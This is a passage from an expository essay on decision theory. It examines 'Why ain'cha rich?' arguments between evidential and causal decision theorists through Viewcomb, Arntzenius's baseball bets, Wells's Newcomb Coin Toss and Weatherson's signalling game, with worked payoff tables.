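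Causalists say that Newcomb's predictor is like this host. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the comparison with an "alphabetical" decision theory, under which an agent always picks the action whose name comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make people rich for following this theory, but that wouldn't show that they choose well. Yudkowsky and Soares think, however, that a game is unfair only if it rewards people for how they decide. Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone he expects to take one box, so people can qualify by predictably taking one box, however they reach that decision.

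The distinction has some force, because a player can respond to a reward for predicted actions by acting differently, but can please Schwarz's host only by having endorsed a different theory. By the same distinction, the game with open boxes is fair, so evidentialists and causalists both do badly in a fair game.

However, Yudkowsky and Soares have to say what it means for an outcome to depend only on the player's behaviour. Schwarz argues that each theory has its own notion of dependence. If evidential dependence is enough, EDT will often do better than FDT in fair games. If the dependence has to be causal, Newcomb's problem isn't fair. On a third reading, FDT does best in many fair games, but Schwarz thinks that reading is tailored to FDT. So calling a game fair doesn't settle which theory's success should count.

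### Paying not to look

Opening the boxes costs an evidentialist almost $800,000 on average, so she would pay to keep one of them closed. Wells turns this into a game called Viewcomb. It uses the boxes from the original Newcomb's problem, but the player may look inside the opaque one for free before choosing, and must pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor has forecast only whether she will take one box or two.

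A causalist looks, since she will take both boxes whatever she sees. An evidentialist knows that if she looks, she too will take both and can expect $101,000. If she pays the fee to avoid looking, she will take one box and can expect $900,000 minus the fee. She is therefore willing to pay up to $799,000.

Her behaviour conflicts with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, according to which it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if doing so costs next to nothing. The usual reasoning is simple. Let E stand for something the agent might learn. If she looks, she can choose whichever option is best given E, so she expects to get

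Σ P(E) × max U(A | E)

where the maximum is over her options. If she doesn't look, she has to choose one option for every E, and the most she can expect is

max Σ P(E) × U(A | E)

The first quantity can't be smaller than the second, because when she chooses separately for each E, she can still pick the same option every time.

This reasoning assumes that an option's present value is the average of its possible later values, weighted by P(E), which isn't generally true of evidential value. Suppose the evidentialist expects to look and then take both boxes, so she is only 10% confident that the opaque box is full. After looking, she will value one-boxing at either $1,000,000 or $0, and the weighted average is 0.1 × 1,000,000 = $100,000. Yet she values one-boxing at $900,000 now, because until she looks inside, taking only the opaque box would be evidence that it is full.

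Arntzenius considers this a defect in EDT. He thinks a rational agent should not be able to foresee that merely learning something will change which option she prefers. He imagines a friend who shares the agent's initial beliefs and values, then learns more, but is allowed to tell her only what to do. Surely she should follow the friend's advice. Her better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend, so she should trust that self too. While the box is closed, an evidentialist prefers one-boxing but knows that her future self will prefer two-boxing whatever she sees.

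The evidentialist can reply that the friend would say "take both" whatever the box contains, so she learns nothing about the box from this advice, and that people who follow it average $101,000. A causalist will reject this reply because it again depends on averages, but it explains why a one-boxer need not be embarrassed about ignoring the friend.

Causalists can't use Viewcomb to argue from wealth, because with a fee of $1,000, evidentialists average $899,000 and causalists $101,000. Only people who look for free and then leave the $1,000 do better, averaging $900,000. Wells calls them insane too, and attributes their wealth to the full boxes they find. A follower of FDT would be one of them, and Yudkowsky and Soares count it as an advantage that FDT never gives information a negative value.

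Still, the evidentialist pays for something she could have had for free by looking and then taking only the opaque box. Like the job candidate who pays the dean to go away, she pays because she expects her later self to do something she now wants to prevent. Isaacs and Levinstein are fairly lenient toward a player who pays $1 in a similar game, since they think it is worth a small sum to stop a later self from making a choice that one now considers a mistake.

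They find it much harder to defend paying when no later choice is at stake. In their example, a prisoner's captors have tossed a fair coin. The captors will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, they show him two lights, one after the other. Each light has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Otherwise it is green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. His captors erase his memory between the lights, so he doesn't know which one he is seeing, and he is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red.

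If he doesn't pay, a red light leaves him 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he pays, he knows he may have caused the light by paying earlier, so it is weaker evidence, and his confidence in tails is only about 86.7% in a version that avoids a dispute about how to treat his memory loss. An evidentialist who cares enough about torture therefore pays. But paying only makes red lights more common and so less worrying. The coin has already landed, and the captors torture half of the people who pay and half of those who don't.

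Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that predicts migraines to send extra false alarms. In Viewcomb the evidentialist can point to her higher earnings, but here she can't. Torture follows a smaller share of her red lights, but she is no less likely to be tortured.

### A bet on the Yankees

In Viewcomb an evidentialist who pays the fee still ends up richer than a causalist. Arntzenius tries to construct a game in which information leaves her poorer. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of baseball games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game, the player must choose one of two bets:

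| Bet | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Back the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Without further information, evidentialists and causalists both bet on the Yankees. But just before the bettor places her bet, someone who perfectly predicts both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win.

If he says she will win, an evidentialist expects to gain $1 by backing the Yankees and $2 by backing the Red Sox. If he says she will lose, she expects to lose $2 on the Yankees and $1 on the Red Sox. She therefore backs the Red Sox every time. Over 100 games with 90 Yankees victories, she loses $90 and wins $20, which leaves her $70 poorer. Someone who always backed the Yankees would win $90 and lose $20, for a gain of $70.

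The bet on the Yankees has smaller winnings and larger losses than the bet on the Red Sox, and its only advantage is that it wins nine times as often. The announcement misleads her because it removes that advantage. Before the announcement, her probability of winning is 90% if she backs the Yankees and 10% if she backs the Red Sox. Afterwards, it is the same for both bets, either 100% or 0%.

According to Arntzenius, a causalist ignores the announcement. She can't influence the games, so she treats the two possible results as her states and remains 90% confident that the Yankees will win. Betting on them has a causal value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = $0.70, and she makes $70 over the 100 games. If he is right, causalists too have a game in which they can ask evidentialists why they aren't rich.

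### Can the bettor believe all of this?

Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent. They rely on Michael Dummett's discussion of whether anyone could sensibly believe that they can affect the past. Dummett argued that three beliefs are hard to combine: that some action of mine reliably accompanies an earlier event, that I am free to choose whether to perform it, and that I can find out whether the event happened without considering what I intend to do. If I learn that the event didn't happen and am still free to act, I can break the correlation, but if I find that I can't break it, I have reason to doubt that I am free.

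The bettor has a similar problem. Suppose the predictor says that she will win, and she believes that this will hold whichever team she backs. She must then think that the Red Sox will win if she backs the Red Sox and that the Yankees will win if she backs the Yankees. If she is also free to choose, the result of the game seems to be up to her. This doesn't fit well with her belief that the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning however she bets. She has to give up something, and the calculation that favours the Red Sox may then no longer hold.

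*“Click!” Bait for Causalists* draws on Dummett to make a related suggestion, that causalists may be wrong about the causal facts in Newcomb problems. If the bettor really could determine the result of the game by choosing a bet, a causalist would have to count that result as an effect of the choice. A causalist who was told that she would win her bet would then back the Red Sox too.

A causalist can answer that the prediction concerns only the bet the player will in fact place, an idea expressed in the title of a blog post about this bet, *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds*. If the predictor knows that she will back the Yankees and that they will win, he truthfully tells her that she will win, but it doesn't follow that she would have won with the other bet. Gallow (2021) similarly argues in *Decision and Foreknowledge* that people should not always take foreknowledge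 for granted while they deliberate.

The series of games also contains no contradiction. In 90 games out of 100, a player who always backs the Red Sox will be told that she is going to lose. The predictor will be right in all 100. If there is an incoherence, it lies in what she has to believe when she chooses.

But the causalist has to form beliefs at that moment too. Arntzenius assumes in a footnote that she has no opinion about which bet she will place. Wells shows what happens when she does. Once the predictor has told her that she will lose, the Yankees win exactly if she backs the Red Sox, so

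P(Yankees win) = 1 − P(she backs the Yankees)

By the causal formula, backing the Yankees is better only if she is more than two-thirds confident that they will win. But if she expects to back them, she must expect them to lose, which makes the Red Sox the better bet until she expects to back the Red Sox, when the Yankees become the better bet. The recommendation keeps changing with her expectations, as it does for the traveller choosing between Aleppo and Damascus.

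A causalist who knows how she makes decisions therefore can't count on the $70. Wells adds an option to pay a small fee before the series to silence the predictor. An evidentialist pays it, because backing the Yankees in all 100 games is worth $140 more to her than backing the Red Sox in all 100. A causalist also pays, because she knows that she won't always back the Yankees if she hears the announcements. So evidentialists are no longer the only ones who avoid free information, and the causalist ends up no richer than the evidentialist.

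### Which bets belong in the average?

Ahmed and Price also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. The objection applies even to a causalist who somehow backs the Yankees every time. The results look different when we sort the games by what the predictor said:

| Bet | After "you will win" | After "you will lose" | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back the Yankees | +$1 (90% of games) | −$2 (10% of games) | +$0.70 |
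| Back the Red Sox | +$2 (10% of games) | −$1 (90% of games) | −$0.70 |

Backing the Red Sox earns $1 more after either announcement. It does worse overall only because people who back the Red Sox usually hear that they will lose. This is another case of Simpson's paradox, like Neal's case of the predictor who sorted people into groups. But here the evidentialist compares people within a group and the causalist points to the overall average, so each seems to be using the other's argument from Neal's case.

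The evidentialist can explain the change by pointing out that the bettor, unlike the players in Neal's game, knows which group she belongs to, because the predictor has just told her. As Wells explains the objection, EDT recommends the Yankees bet before the announcement and the Red Sox bet after it, and each time she expects the recommended bet to do better. Arntzenius gets the result that EDT recommends the bet with the lower expected return by combining the advice she receives after the announcement with the averages that were relevant before it.

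In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed gives a corresponding account of what "foreseeably" should mean in the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. As Schwarz reports it, an outcome is foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it on the evidence she has when she chooses. Someone who sees that a transparent box is empty can't foresee getting a million from it, whatever she does. Someone who knows that she will win her bet can foresee $2 from the Red Sox and only $1 from the Yankees. So evidentialists don't foreseeably do worse in either game, but two-boxers still foreseeably do worse in the original Newcomb's problem, because they can't see into the opaque box.

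Schwarz accepts that this follows from the definition but asks why we should judge a decision rule by it. Ahmed's test computes each option's expected payoff at the time of choice, using probabilities conditional on choosing that option. This is the evidential formula, so the argument for EDT assumes EDT. Wells found the same fault in the version based on expected returns.

The argument looked more persuasive in its original form because it seemed to rely only on a track record. Anyone could see that the one-boxers were getting rich, whichever theory she accepted. But a person who always backed the Yankees would visibly get rich too, so if the record is enough in Newcomb's problem, it should also be enough in the baseball game. If we first have to sort the record by what each player knew, we need a reason to sort it that way.

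One can defend sorting by evidence without mentioning EDT. A person has to decide using what she knows, so it seems natural to compare her with others who knew the same. But causalists can accept that advice should depend on the agent's evidence and still deny that her choice should count as part of that evidence. The defence explains why Eva should use the announcement, but not why she should value each bet by supposing that the announcement would hold whichever one she took.

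Schwarz thinks the dispute is really about when two people face the same choice. Followers of FDT count two players with transparent boxes as facing the same choice even if one sees a million and the other sees nothing. Ahmed requires the players to have the same information. Schwarz requires all relevant facts outside their control to be the same, including what is in the boxes. Each standard favours a different theory in Newcomb's problem or its transparent version, and Schwarz admits he has no neutral argument for his own. He concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question in disputes between decision rules.

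That conclusion seems a little too strong. In Coin Toss, Watson earns more than Dudley on all three ways of counting, so we don't need to choose one before criticizing Dudley's habit of paying $3,000 for nothing.

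## A coin toss with equal chances for everyone

Wells tries to use that easy verdict against evidentialists. He keeps the coin, the box and the price from Coin Toss and adds a predictor who controls a light but can't affect the money. In this game, Newcomb Coin Toss, on average evidentialists lose money and causalists gain it, although both face equally good boxes.

### The coin, the forecast and the light

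As in Coin Toss, a distributor's fair coin decides whether the box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The predictor then forecasts whether the player will buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free, and sets the light by these rules:

| Contents | He expected her to buy | He expected her to take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Check | A second coin toss decides | On |
| Invoice | Off | A second coin toss decides |

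The player knows the rules and makes two choices. At the first stage she can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to go on without seeing it. At the second stage she can pay for the box or take it for free and, as before, paying brings no advantage.

The opportunity reply cannot excuse lower earnings here. The distributor's coin lands before the predictor acts, so buyers find the check as often as people who take the box for free.

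### Why the light makes buying look good

Suppose for now that the predictor is never wrong. Imagine 100 people who are going to buy the box and 100 who are going to take it for free, all of whom look at the light. Fifty in each group have a check and fifty have an invoice. On average, the rules sort them like this:

| Group | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| 100 buyers | 25 checks, no invoices | 25 checks, 50 invoices |
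| 100 who take it for free | 50 checks, 25 invoices | No checks, 25 invoices |

Every buyer who sees the light on has a check and gains $3,000. People who see it on and take the box for free average only (50 × 6,000 − 25 × 4,000) / 75 = $2,667, because a third of them have invoices. When the light is off, buyers lose $3,667 on average and the others lose $4,000. So whether the light is on or off, buyers do $333 better on average than the others.

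The player's choice can be evidence about a fair coin that nobody predicted, because the light depends on both the coin and the forecast. Learning about a common effect can link two things that are otherwise unrelated. For example, rain and lawn sprinklers may have nothing to do with each other, but once we know that the grass is wet, finding the sprinkler off makes rain more likely. Similarly, once the player knows that the light is on, a forecast that she would buy makes a check more likely, and her buying is evidence of that forecast.

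Wells works out the probabilities for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The light comes on in a quarter of the cases where he expects a purchase and in three quarters of the others. If the player buys, the chance that it is on is therefore 0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.255. Given that she buys and sees the light on, the chance that he expected this is 0.2475 / 0.255, or about 0.97. If he did expect it, the box must hold a check. If he didn't, it holds one with probability 2/3. So

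P(check | she buys, light on) = 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.67 ≈ 0.99

and buying has an evidential value of about 0.99 × 3,000 − 0.01 × 7,000 = $2,900. The same steps give the other values, shown here to the nearest dollar along with the probability of a check:

| Choice | Light on | Light off | Before seeing the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy for $3,000 | +$2,902 (99%) | −$3,678 (33%) | −$2,000 (50%) |
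| Take it for free | +$2,678 (67%) | −$3,902 (1%) | +$1,000 (50%) |

An evidentialist who has looked at the lamp buys the box whatever she saw, since buying comes out $224 ahead either way. Before she looks, buying comes out $3,000 behind, because a lit lamp is good news and buyers see one in only 25.5% of rounds, compared with 74.5% for people who take the box for free. The baseball bets involve the same kind of reversal.

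The preference for buying at $3,000 disappears if the predictor is right less than about 96.8% of the time. If he were right 90% of the time, as in the earlier versions of Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist who had seen the light would prefer the free box by about $619. This weakness is minor, since Wells could lower the price. At $2,000, the evidentialist would buy even if the predictor were right only 90% of the time.

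An evidentialist might also take the box for free if she could already feel the inclinations the predictor relied on, like the smoker who notices her desire. Ellery Eells defended EDT this way in the early 1980s, but Isaacs and Levinstein think it is unclear whether the defence works in Wells's game. Wells assumes that the choice remains good evidence of the forecast.

### Paying to stay in the dark

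Eva, who takes one box in Newcomb's problem, now plays this game every month. Wells assumes that she is reflective, meaning that she knows which theory she will follow at the second stage. Her reasoning at the first stage runs as follows:

1. If she looks at the light, she will buy the box, whatever she sees.
2. The coin is fair, so she can then expect 0.5 × 3,000 + 0.5 × (−7,000) = −$2,000.
3. If she pays the fee, she will learn nothing new and will take the box for free.
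4. She can then expect 0.5 × 4,000 + 0.5 × (−6,000) = −$1,000.

So she pays. She would pay anything up to $3,000, because that is what her later self would otherwise waste on the box.

Casey, the causalist, can't influence what the box contains. If x is her confidence that it holds a check, the causal value of buying it is 10,000x − 7,000 and that of taking it for free is 10,000x − 4,000. Taking it for free is therefore $3,000 better whatever x is. Her preference is stable, which is an advantage over the baseball bets, where a causalist's preference kept changing with her expectations about her own choice. Casey knows she will take the box for free whatever the light shows, so she has no reason to pay the fee.

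Eva loses $1,000 a month on average, and Casey gains $1,000. After a year, Eva can expect to be $12,000 poorer and Casey $12,000 richer. Both take the box for free every time, so the whole difference comes from the fee. Whichever way the coin lands, Eva is exactly $2,000 worse off than if she had looked at the light and then taken the free box.

The fee's size determines whether she loses money. With a fee of $500, she would gain $500 a month, $500 less than Casey. In Viewcomb she also pays to avoid information, but there she ends up far richer than the causalist, while here paying only protects her from her own later choice.

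### "Why ya poor?"

In 1981, Lewis looked for a game of this kind so that two-boxers would have an answer when one-boxers asked them why they weren't rich. He concluded that no such game existed. Wells explains that Lewis wanted a game in which an evidentialist is certain, when she chooses, that the choice her theory calls irrational has been richly rewarded in advance. That game is impossible, because her certainty would make the choice rational by her own standard. Newcomb Coin Toss avoids this obstacle because it rewards no choice in advance.

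Wells then argues as he did about Watson and Dudley. Reflective causalists are richer on average than reflective evidentialists in this game. He takes the best explanation to be that CDT's advice here is rational and EDT's is irrational, and concludes that EDT is false. Evidentialists cannot explain the difference in wealth the way causalists do in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers find fuller boxes.

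Wells also compares what each player envies. In Newcomb's problem, Casey would like the full boxes that Eva finds, but she doesn't wish she had left the $1,000 behind. In the new game, Eva can envy only Casey's decisions. She would like to look at the light and then take the box for free, as Casey does.

An evidentialist can accept this description and argue that she is poor only because she can't bind herself, not because of her theory. Suppose she could bind herself at the start to look at the light and then take the free box. That plan has an evidential value of $1,000, so she would adopt it and earn as much as Casey.

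To answer this, Wells separates two versions of the game. In the first, the player writes both choices on a card, hands it to a proxy, and watches from a soundproof glass cell while the proxy carries them out. Evidentialists do as well as causalists in this version. Wells's argument concerns only the second version, in which the player has to make each choice herself when the time comes. He follows the philosopher John Pollock in holding that something is an option for an agent only if she is certain that she would do it if she tried. Eva has good evidence that she would buy the box after looking, so looking and then taking it for free is not an option for her at the start.

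However, being unable to bind oneself doesn't explain the difference in earnings, because Casey can't bind herself either. The explanation has to be something that differs between the groups. Meacham's weaker replacement for the Binding Principle doesn't protect EDT either, because CDT avoids the bad result without binding.

Wells also finds it troubling that, according to EDT, Eva should become a causalist during the game if she could. A theory may reasonably imply that people should abandon it when they expect to lose information or acquire different values, or when they face infinitely many decisions, like Eve with the apple. None of these conditions applies to Eva, who expects to be just as rational after seeing the light as before.

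This last complaint is weaker than it may seem, because CDT would also advise Casey to become a one-boxer if she could do so before Newcomb's predictor examined her. Casey would gain from the change because it would put more money in the box. In Wells's game, becoming a causalist has no effect on the box and only keeps Eva from paying for nothing.

### Do Eva and Casey face the same choice?

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which evidentialists do worse than causalists despite having the same opportunities. He argues that Wells's example can generate four decision problems and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each, though typically because they have better opportunities.

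As Weatherson explains the complaint, Eva and Casey have different evidence at the first stage. Eva knows that she will follow EDT after looking at the light, and Casey knows that she will follow CDT. Eva therefore expects to lose $2,000 by looking, while Casey expects to gain $1,000. If their evidence differs in this way, the fact that only one of them pays is no sign that either is choosing badly.

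Wells's own figures show how such a division can favour the evidentialist. The table below is a reconstruction from those figures, not a copy of Ahmed's list. It compares players only with others who know the same things when they choose:

| What the player knows | Evidentialist | Causalist |
|---|---|---|
| If she looks, she will buy | Pays the fee: −$1,000 | Pays the fee: −$1,000 |
| If she looks, she will take it for free | Looks: +$1,000 | Looks: +$1,000 |
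| The light is on | Buys: +$2,902 | Takes it for free: +$2,678 |
| The light is off | Buys: −$3,678 | Takes it for free: −$3,902 |

The theories agree about the first two situations. Weatherson notes that a causalist who expected to become an evidentialist before the second stage would pay the fee. An evidentialist who expected to become a causalist would not pay it. In the other two situations, evidentialists come out $224 ahead. A causalist can give her usual explanation for this, because the boxes are equally good across the whole game but not among people who have seen the same light. Among people who see the light on, 99% of the buyers have a check, but only 67% of the others do.

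So the evidentialist does worse only when we combine the two stages and let each player's beliefs follow from her own theory. This is a serious problem for the argument as Wells states it. Even Isaacs and Levinstein, who reject EDT because of their case of the prisoner and the red lights, agree with Ahmed that Wells's players don't face the same decision problem.

Ahmed offers another case in which the players have equal opportunities and the causalists end up poorer. In the game show from *Frustration and Delay*, for example, every contestant faces one box with $1,000,000 and one with nothing. A causalist refuses a free $1,000 so that she can pick a box immediately. If the producers' predictions are right 99% of the time, she averages $10,000, while an evidentialist accepts the $1,000 and averages $11,000.

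The two games are closely alike, because in each the player passes up a better sequence of choices because of what she expects to choose later. A causalist who immediately takes box A would have been $1,000 richer, wherever the million was, if she had accepted the money first and then taken A. Eva would have been $2,000 richer, whatever was in her box, if she had kept the fee and then taken the box for free.

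This makes it risky for a causalist to criticize Eva for carrying out a plan she knew to be worse than another. The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses the principle behind the simplest argument for two-boxing, that one should not choose an act when one knows that some identifiable alternative would have left one better off. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. Eva breaks the sequence version when she pays the fee, but so does the causalist on the game show, so the principle also refutes CDT if it refutes EDT.

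### Would the complaint also disqualify Newcomb's problem?

Weatherson thinks Ahmed's complaint is unfair to Wells, because the players' beliefs also differ in the original Newcomb's problem. A causalist expects to take both boxes, so she thinks the opaque box is probably empty. An evidentialist expects to take only the opaque box, so she thinks it is probably full. If we may not compare people whose beliefs differ because they expect to choose differently, we may not compare one-boxers with two-boxers. The argument that one-boxers choose better because they are richer would then fail in Newcomb's problem, the game it was designed for.

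An evidentialist can try to state her complaint more narrowly. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor, both players agree that the expected return is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. These figures don't depend on how confident either player is that she will take one box. In Wells's game, the players disagree about the expected return of looking at the light, which is −$2,000 for Eva and $1,000 for Casey. The evidentialist could therefore say that a comparison is fair only if each option has the same expected return for everyone compared. This rule disqualifies Wells's comparison but not her own.

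But expected return is the evidentialist's measure of an option's value. By the causal formula, one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is worth $900,000 to someone who is sure she will take one box, and $100,000 to someone who is sure she will take both. A causalist who used her own measure to decide which comparisons are fair would therefore reject the comparison in Newcomb's problem too. So Weatherson's rejoinder shows that Ahmed must rely on EDT if his complaint is not to count against the original argument as well, though it doesn't show that the complaint is inconsistent.

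### Does a later choice belong to one's circumstances?

Wells is open to an objection that doesn't rely on EDT. His demand for equal opportunity concerns the agents' circumstances, by which he means states in Lewis's sense, and these include how outcomes depend on what an agent does now. If Eva looks at the first stage, she will go on to waste $3,000, whereas Casey won't if she looks. By this definition, their circumstances differ systematically when they decide whether to pay the fee, even though their boxes are equally good.

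Schwarz, who defends two-boxing, requires that the relevant facts outside the players' control be the same, which seems to commit him to a similar verdict. If Eva can't bind herself, then what she would do after seeing the light is arguably outside her control at the first stage.

Wells could reply that Eva's later choice, unlike the colour of someone's eyes, comes from the theory being tested, and that bad results caused by a theory's own advice shouldn't be excused as the agent's misfortune. This is a good answer if we are evaluating EDT as a guide to the whole game. People who follow EDT from start to finish do worse than people who follow CDT from start to finish, and the difference isn't due to the coin or the predictor. But the reply doesn't show that paying the fee is irrational. Eva is right to pay, given what she would do if she didn't, and a causalist with the same expectations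 would pay too.

So if Eva makes a mistake, it must be her readiness to buy the box after seeing the light. She never buys it, because she pays the fee every month to prevent herself from doing so. The choice at the second stage is a small Newcomb problem, in which buying means giving up $3,000 that she could have kept in every state, in return for evidence that the box is better. An evidentialist who isn't embarrassed about forgoing $1,000 in Newcomb's problem has no new reason to be embarrassed here.

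The evidentialist does face one difficulty in Wells's game that she didn't have in Newcomb's problem. Before Newcomb's predictor makes his forecast, evidentialists and causalists agree that it would be best to be a person who takes one box, and the evidentialist can say that her choice matches this judgment. Before the distributor tosses the coin in Wells's game, both sides agree that it would be best to take the box for free whatever the light shows, but under EDT she abandons that policy as soon as she sees the light. Causalists can point out that they keep to it. However, they can't treat departing from the best advance policy as proof of irrationality, because they depart from it themselves when they take two boxes in Newcomb's problem.

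## A signalling game that reverses the ranking

An evidentialist can object to Wells's game because Eva and Casey know different things about their own later choices. Weatherson describes another game in which evidentialists earn less than some causalists, and he thinks it avoids this objection. It is a signalling game, in which one player knows a fact and the other tries to infer it from the first player's actions.

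### A coin, an announcement and a guess

Before the game starts, a predictor forecasts the player's strategy, meaning what she will do if a coin lands heads and what she will do if it lands tails. Someone then tosses a fair coin and shows the result to her but not to him. She announces "Up" or "Down". He hears this and guesses how the coin landed, caring only about being right. Weatherson gives her payoffs in units of utility, but we can read them as dollars:

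| Coin | She announces | He guesses heads | He guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | $40 | $400 |
| Heads | Down | $0 | $0 |
| Tails | Up | $40 | $28 |
| Tails | Down | $0 | $44 |

The player can influence the guess but not the forecast. If the predictor expected Up after heads and Down after tails, he can infer the result from her announcement. If he expected the same announcement either way, he learns nothing and tosses a coin to choose his guess. He also tosses a coin if she makes an announcement he didn't expect after either result. Weatherson assumes that the forecasts are always right, or right so often that the exceptions don't affect what the player should do.

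After heads, Up pays at least $40 and Down pays nothing. Every theory therefore recommends Up, and the predictor knows this. After tails, her expected payoff depends on what he forecast:

| He expected, after tails | She announces | How he guesses | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Tosses a coin, having learned nothing | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 28 = $34 |
| Up | Down | Tosses a coin, because she surprised him | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 44 = $22 |
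| Down | Up | Wrongly infers heads | $40 |
| Down | Down | Correctly infers tails | $44 |

### Forty-two dollars against 127

Suppose Erica and Chloe, the contestants from Gallow's dialogue, play this game many times. Erica is an evidentialist. After tails, she can expect $34 if she says Up and $44 if she says Down, because the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen her choice, so she says Down. As a result, when she says Up after heads, he knows the coin landed heads, and she gets only $40. Her average is ($40 + $44) / 2 = $42.

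Chloe follows Gallow's causal theory, which agrees with her final rule in the dialogue when there are only two options. She compares the announcements with the forecast held fixed. If he expected Up, saying Up earns her 34 − 22 = $12 more than saying Down would. If he expected Down, saying Down earns her 44 − 40 = $4 more than saying Up would. She therefore says Up after both heads and tails. The predictor cannot infer anything from this, so he always tosses his own coin, and the four outcomes in which she says Up are equally likely. Her average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = $127.

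Chloe earns $10 less than Erica after tails and $180 more after heads, although both of them say Up after heads. Chloe would also have said Up after tails, so the predictor can't infer heads from her saying Up. He guesses tails half of the time, and she then collects $400.

Other causalists do no better than Erica. Both announcements are ratifiable after tails, and Arntzenius and Gustafsson choose between ratifiable options as an evidentialist would, so their followers say Down and average $42. Wedgwood, Barnett and Podgorski agree with Gallow. Spencer and Fusco permit either announcement. On Joyce's theory, the answer depends on the player's initial confidence, q, that she will say Up. Up has a causal value of 34q + 40(1 − q), and Down has one of 22q + 44(1 − q). These are equal when q is 1/4, so the player settles on Up if she starts above 25% and on Down if she starts below it.

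The game therefore doesn't show that causalists in general are richer, but Weatherson needs only one causal theory with higher average earnings than EDT.

### A payoff that can no longer occur

Now replace the $400 with an unknown amount x. As long as x is greater than zero, Up still beats Down after heads, so neither player changes anything she does. Erica still averages $42. Chloe averages

(40 + x + 40 + 28) / 4 = (108 + x) / 4

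which equals $42 when x is $60. If x is $100, she averages $52 and is richer than Erica. If x is $50, she averages $39.50 and is poorer.

So the value of x determines which theory the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument supports. Yet Erica and Chloe disagree only about what to say after tails, and the player can receive x only after heads. Once the coin has landed tails, neither theory's recommendation depends on x. Nor does x affect the predictor, since he cares only about guessing correctly.

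Weatherson regards this as the deepest lesson of the game. He calls both theories consequentialist in a sense that the economist Peter Hammond made popular, meaning that what an agent should do at a given point depends only on what can still happen from there. Gustafsson's money pumps rely on much the same premise, which he calls decision-tree separability. Under the argument from riches, a theory is instead judged by how well an agent would have done by adopting it before the game began. A choice can therefore count as better or worse because of outcomes that were already impossible when the agent made it.

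The players would also pay for different commitments if they could bind themselves before the predictor made his forecast. With x at $400, Erica would pay up to $85 to commit to saying Up whatever the coin shows. With x at $20, Chloe would average only $32, so she would pay up to $10 to commit to saying Down after tails. Each can see in advance that a different strategy would serve her better, but neither would choose it after tails if she were free to decide then.

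### What the evidentialist can still say

Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't coherently use the argument from riches, because if it refutes CDT in Newcomb's problem, it also refutes EDT here. Weatherson's article appeared in *Analysis* in 2024, and its PhilArchive entry lists no works that cite it. But replies to earlier cases suggest how an evidentialist might answer.

An evidentialist could repeat Ahmed's complaint about Wells's game, that the players being compared have different evidence. Weatherson replies that after tails, Erica and Chloe agree that they would have said Up after heads and that the predictor foresaw this. They still differ in one belief. Erica thinks he probably expected her to say Down after tails, while Chloe thinks he expected Up. But, as with Wells's game, an evidentialist who objects to this difference must also give up her original comparison in Newcomb's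 problem.

She does better to look at each choice separately. After tails, where the players choose differently, Erica earns $44 and Chloe averages $34. After heads, Chloe earns more, but both make the same choice, so the gap can't show that Erica chose badly. By Ahmed's standard, which counts only what an agent can foresee when she chooses, Erica never picks an announcement that foreseeably does worse. The value of x then doesn't affect the comparison after tails, as Weatherson's own diagnosis suggests it shouldn't.

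This answer is coherent, which makes Weatherson's conclusion look slightly too strong. But the evidentialist can no longer appeal simply to the fact that people who follow her theory get rich, because people who follow Gallow's theory get richer in this game. She has to compare expected returns conditional on each choice instead, and Schwarz has already objected that this test is EDT's own formula. She might also say that Chloe is richer only because the predictor leaves $400 within her reach, but that is the opportunity reply, which evidentialists reject when two-boxers use it.

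Weatherson does not take the game to be an argument against EDT itself, since Down is a sensible thing to say after tails and almost always brings the highest payoff in the table for that case. Nor does he think it supports Gallow's theory, whose followers earn less than evidentialists in Newcomb's problem. He holds that earning more in one game means little if the rival theory earns more in another. He suspects that no consequentialist theory can coherently rely on the argument from higher earnings, but he hasn't proved this.

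He also leaves out theories that evaluate whole policies, such as functional decision theory. Someone who follows such a theory chooses what to say after heads and after tails as a single strategy, so x matters to her even when the coin has landed tails. She says Up after tails if x is above $60 and Down if it is below, and either way she earns as much as the richer of Erica and Chloe. This game therefore doesn't undermine her use of the argument from riches. Weatherson rejects such theories on other grounds, especially their advice when the agent knows that a generally reliable predictor has made a mistake.

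### Paying to make bad news less bad

Isaacs and Levinstein go further than Weatherson because they think EDT is false. In 1981 Lewis compared evidentialists to ostriches, accusing them of choosing acts for the good news they bring rather than for their effects. Isaacs and Levinstein try to support this charge, but they don't think Newcomb's problem proves it, because followers of functional decision theory also take one box, and they don't do so for the sake of good news.

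Their own case involves a prisoner who will be tortured if a coin landed tails. There are two lights, each of which normally has a 90% chance of being red after tails and a 10% chance after heads. At a red light, the prisoner can pay $1 to make any later light red. An evidentialist would pay, but a causalist or a follower of functional decision theory would not, because nothing the prisoner does can influence the coin.

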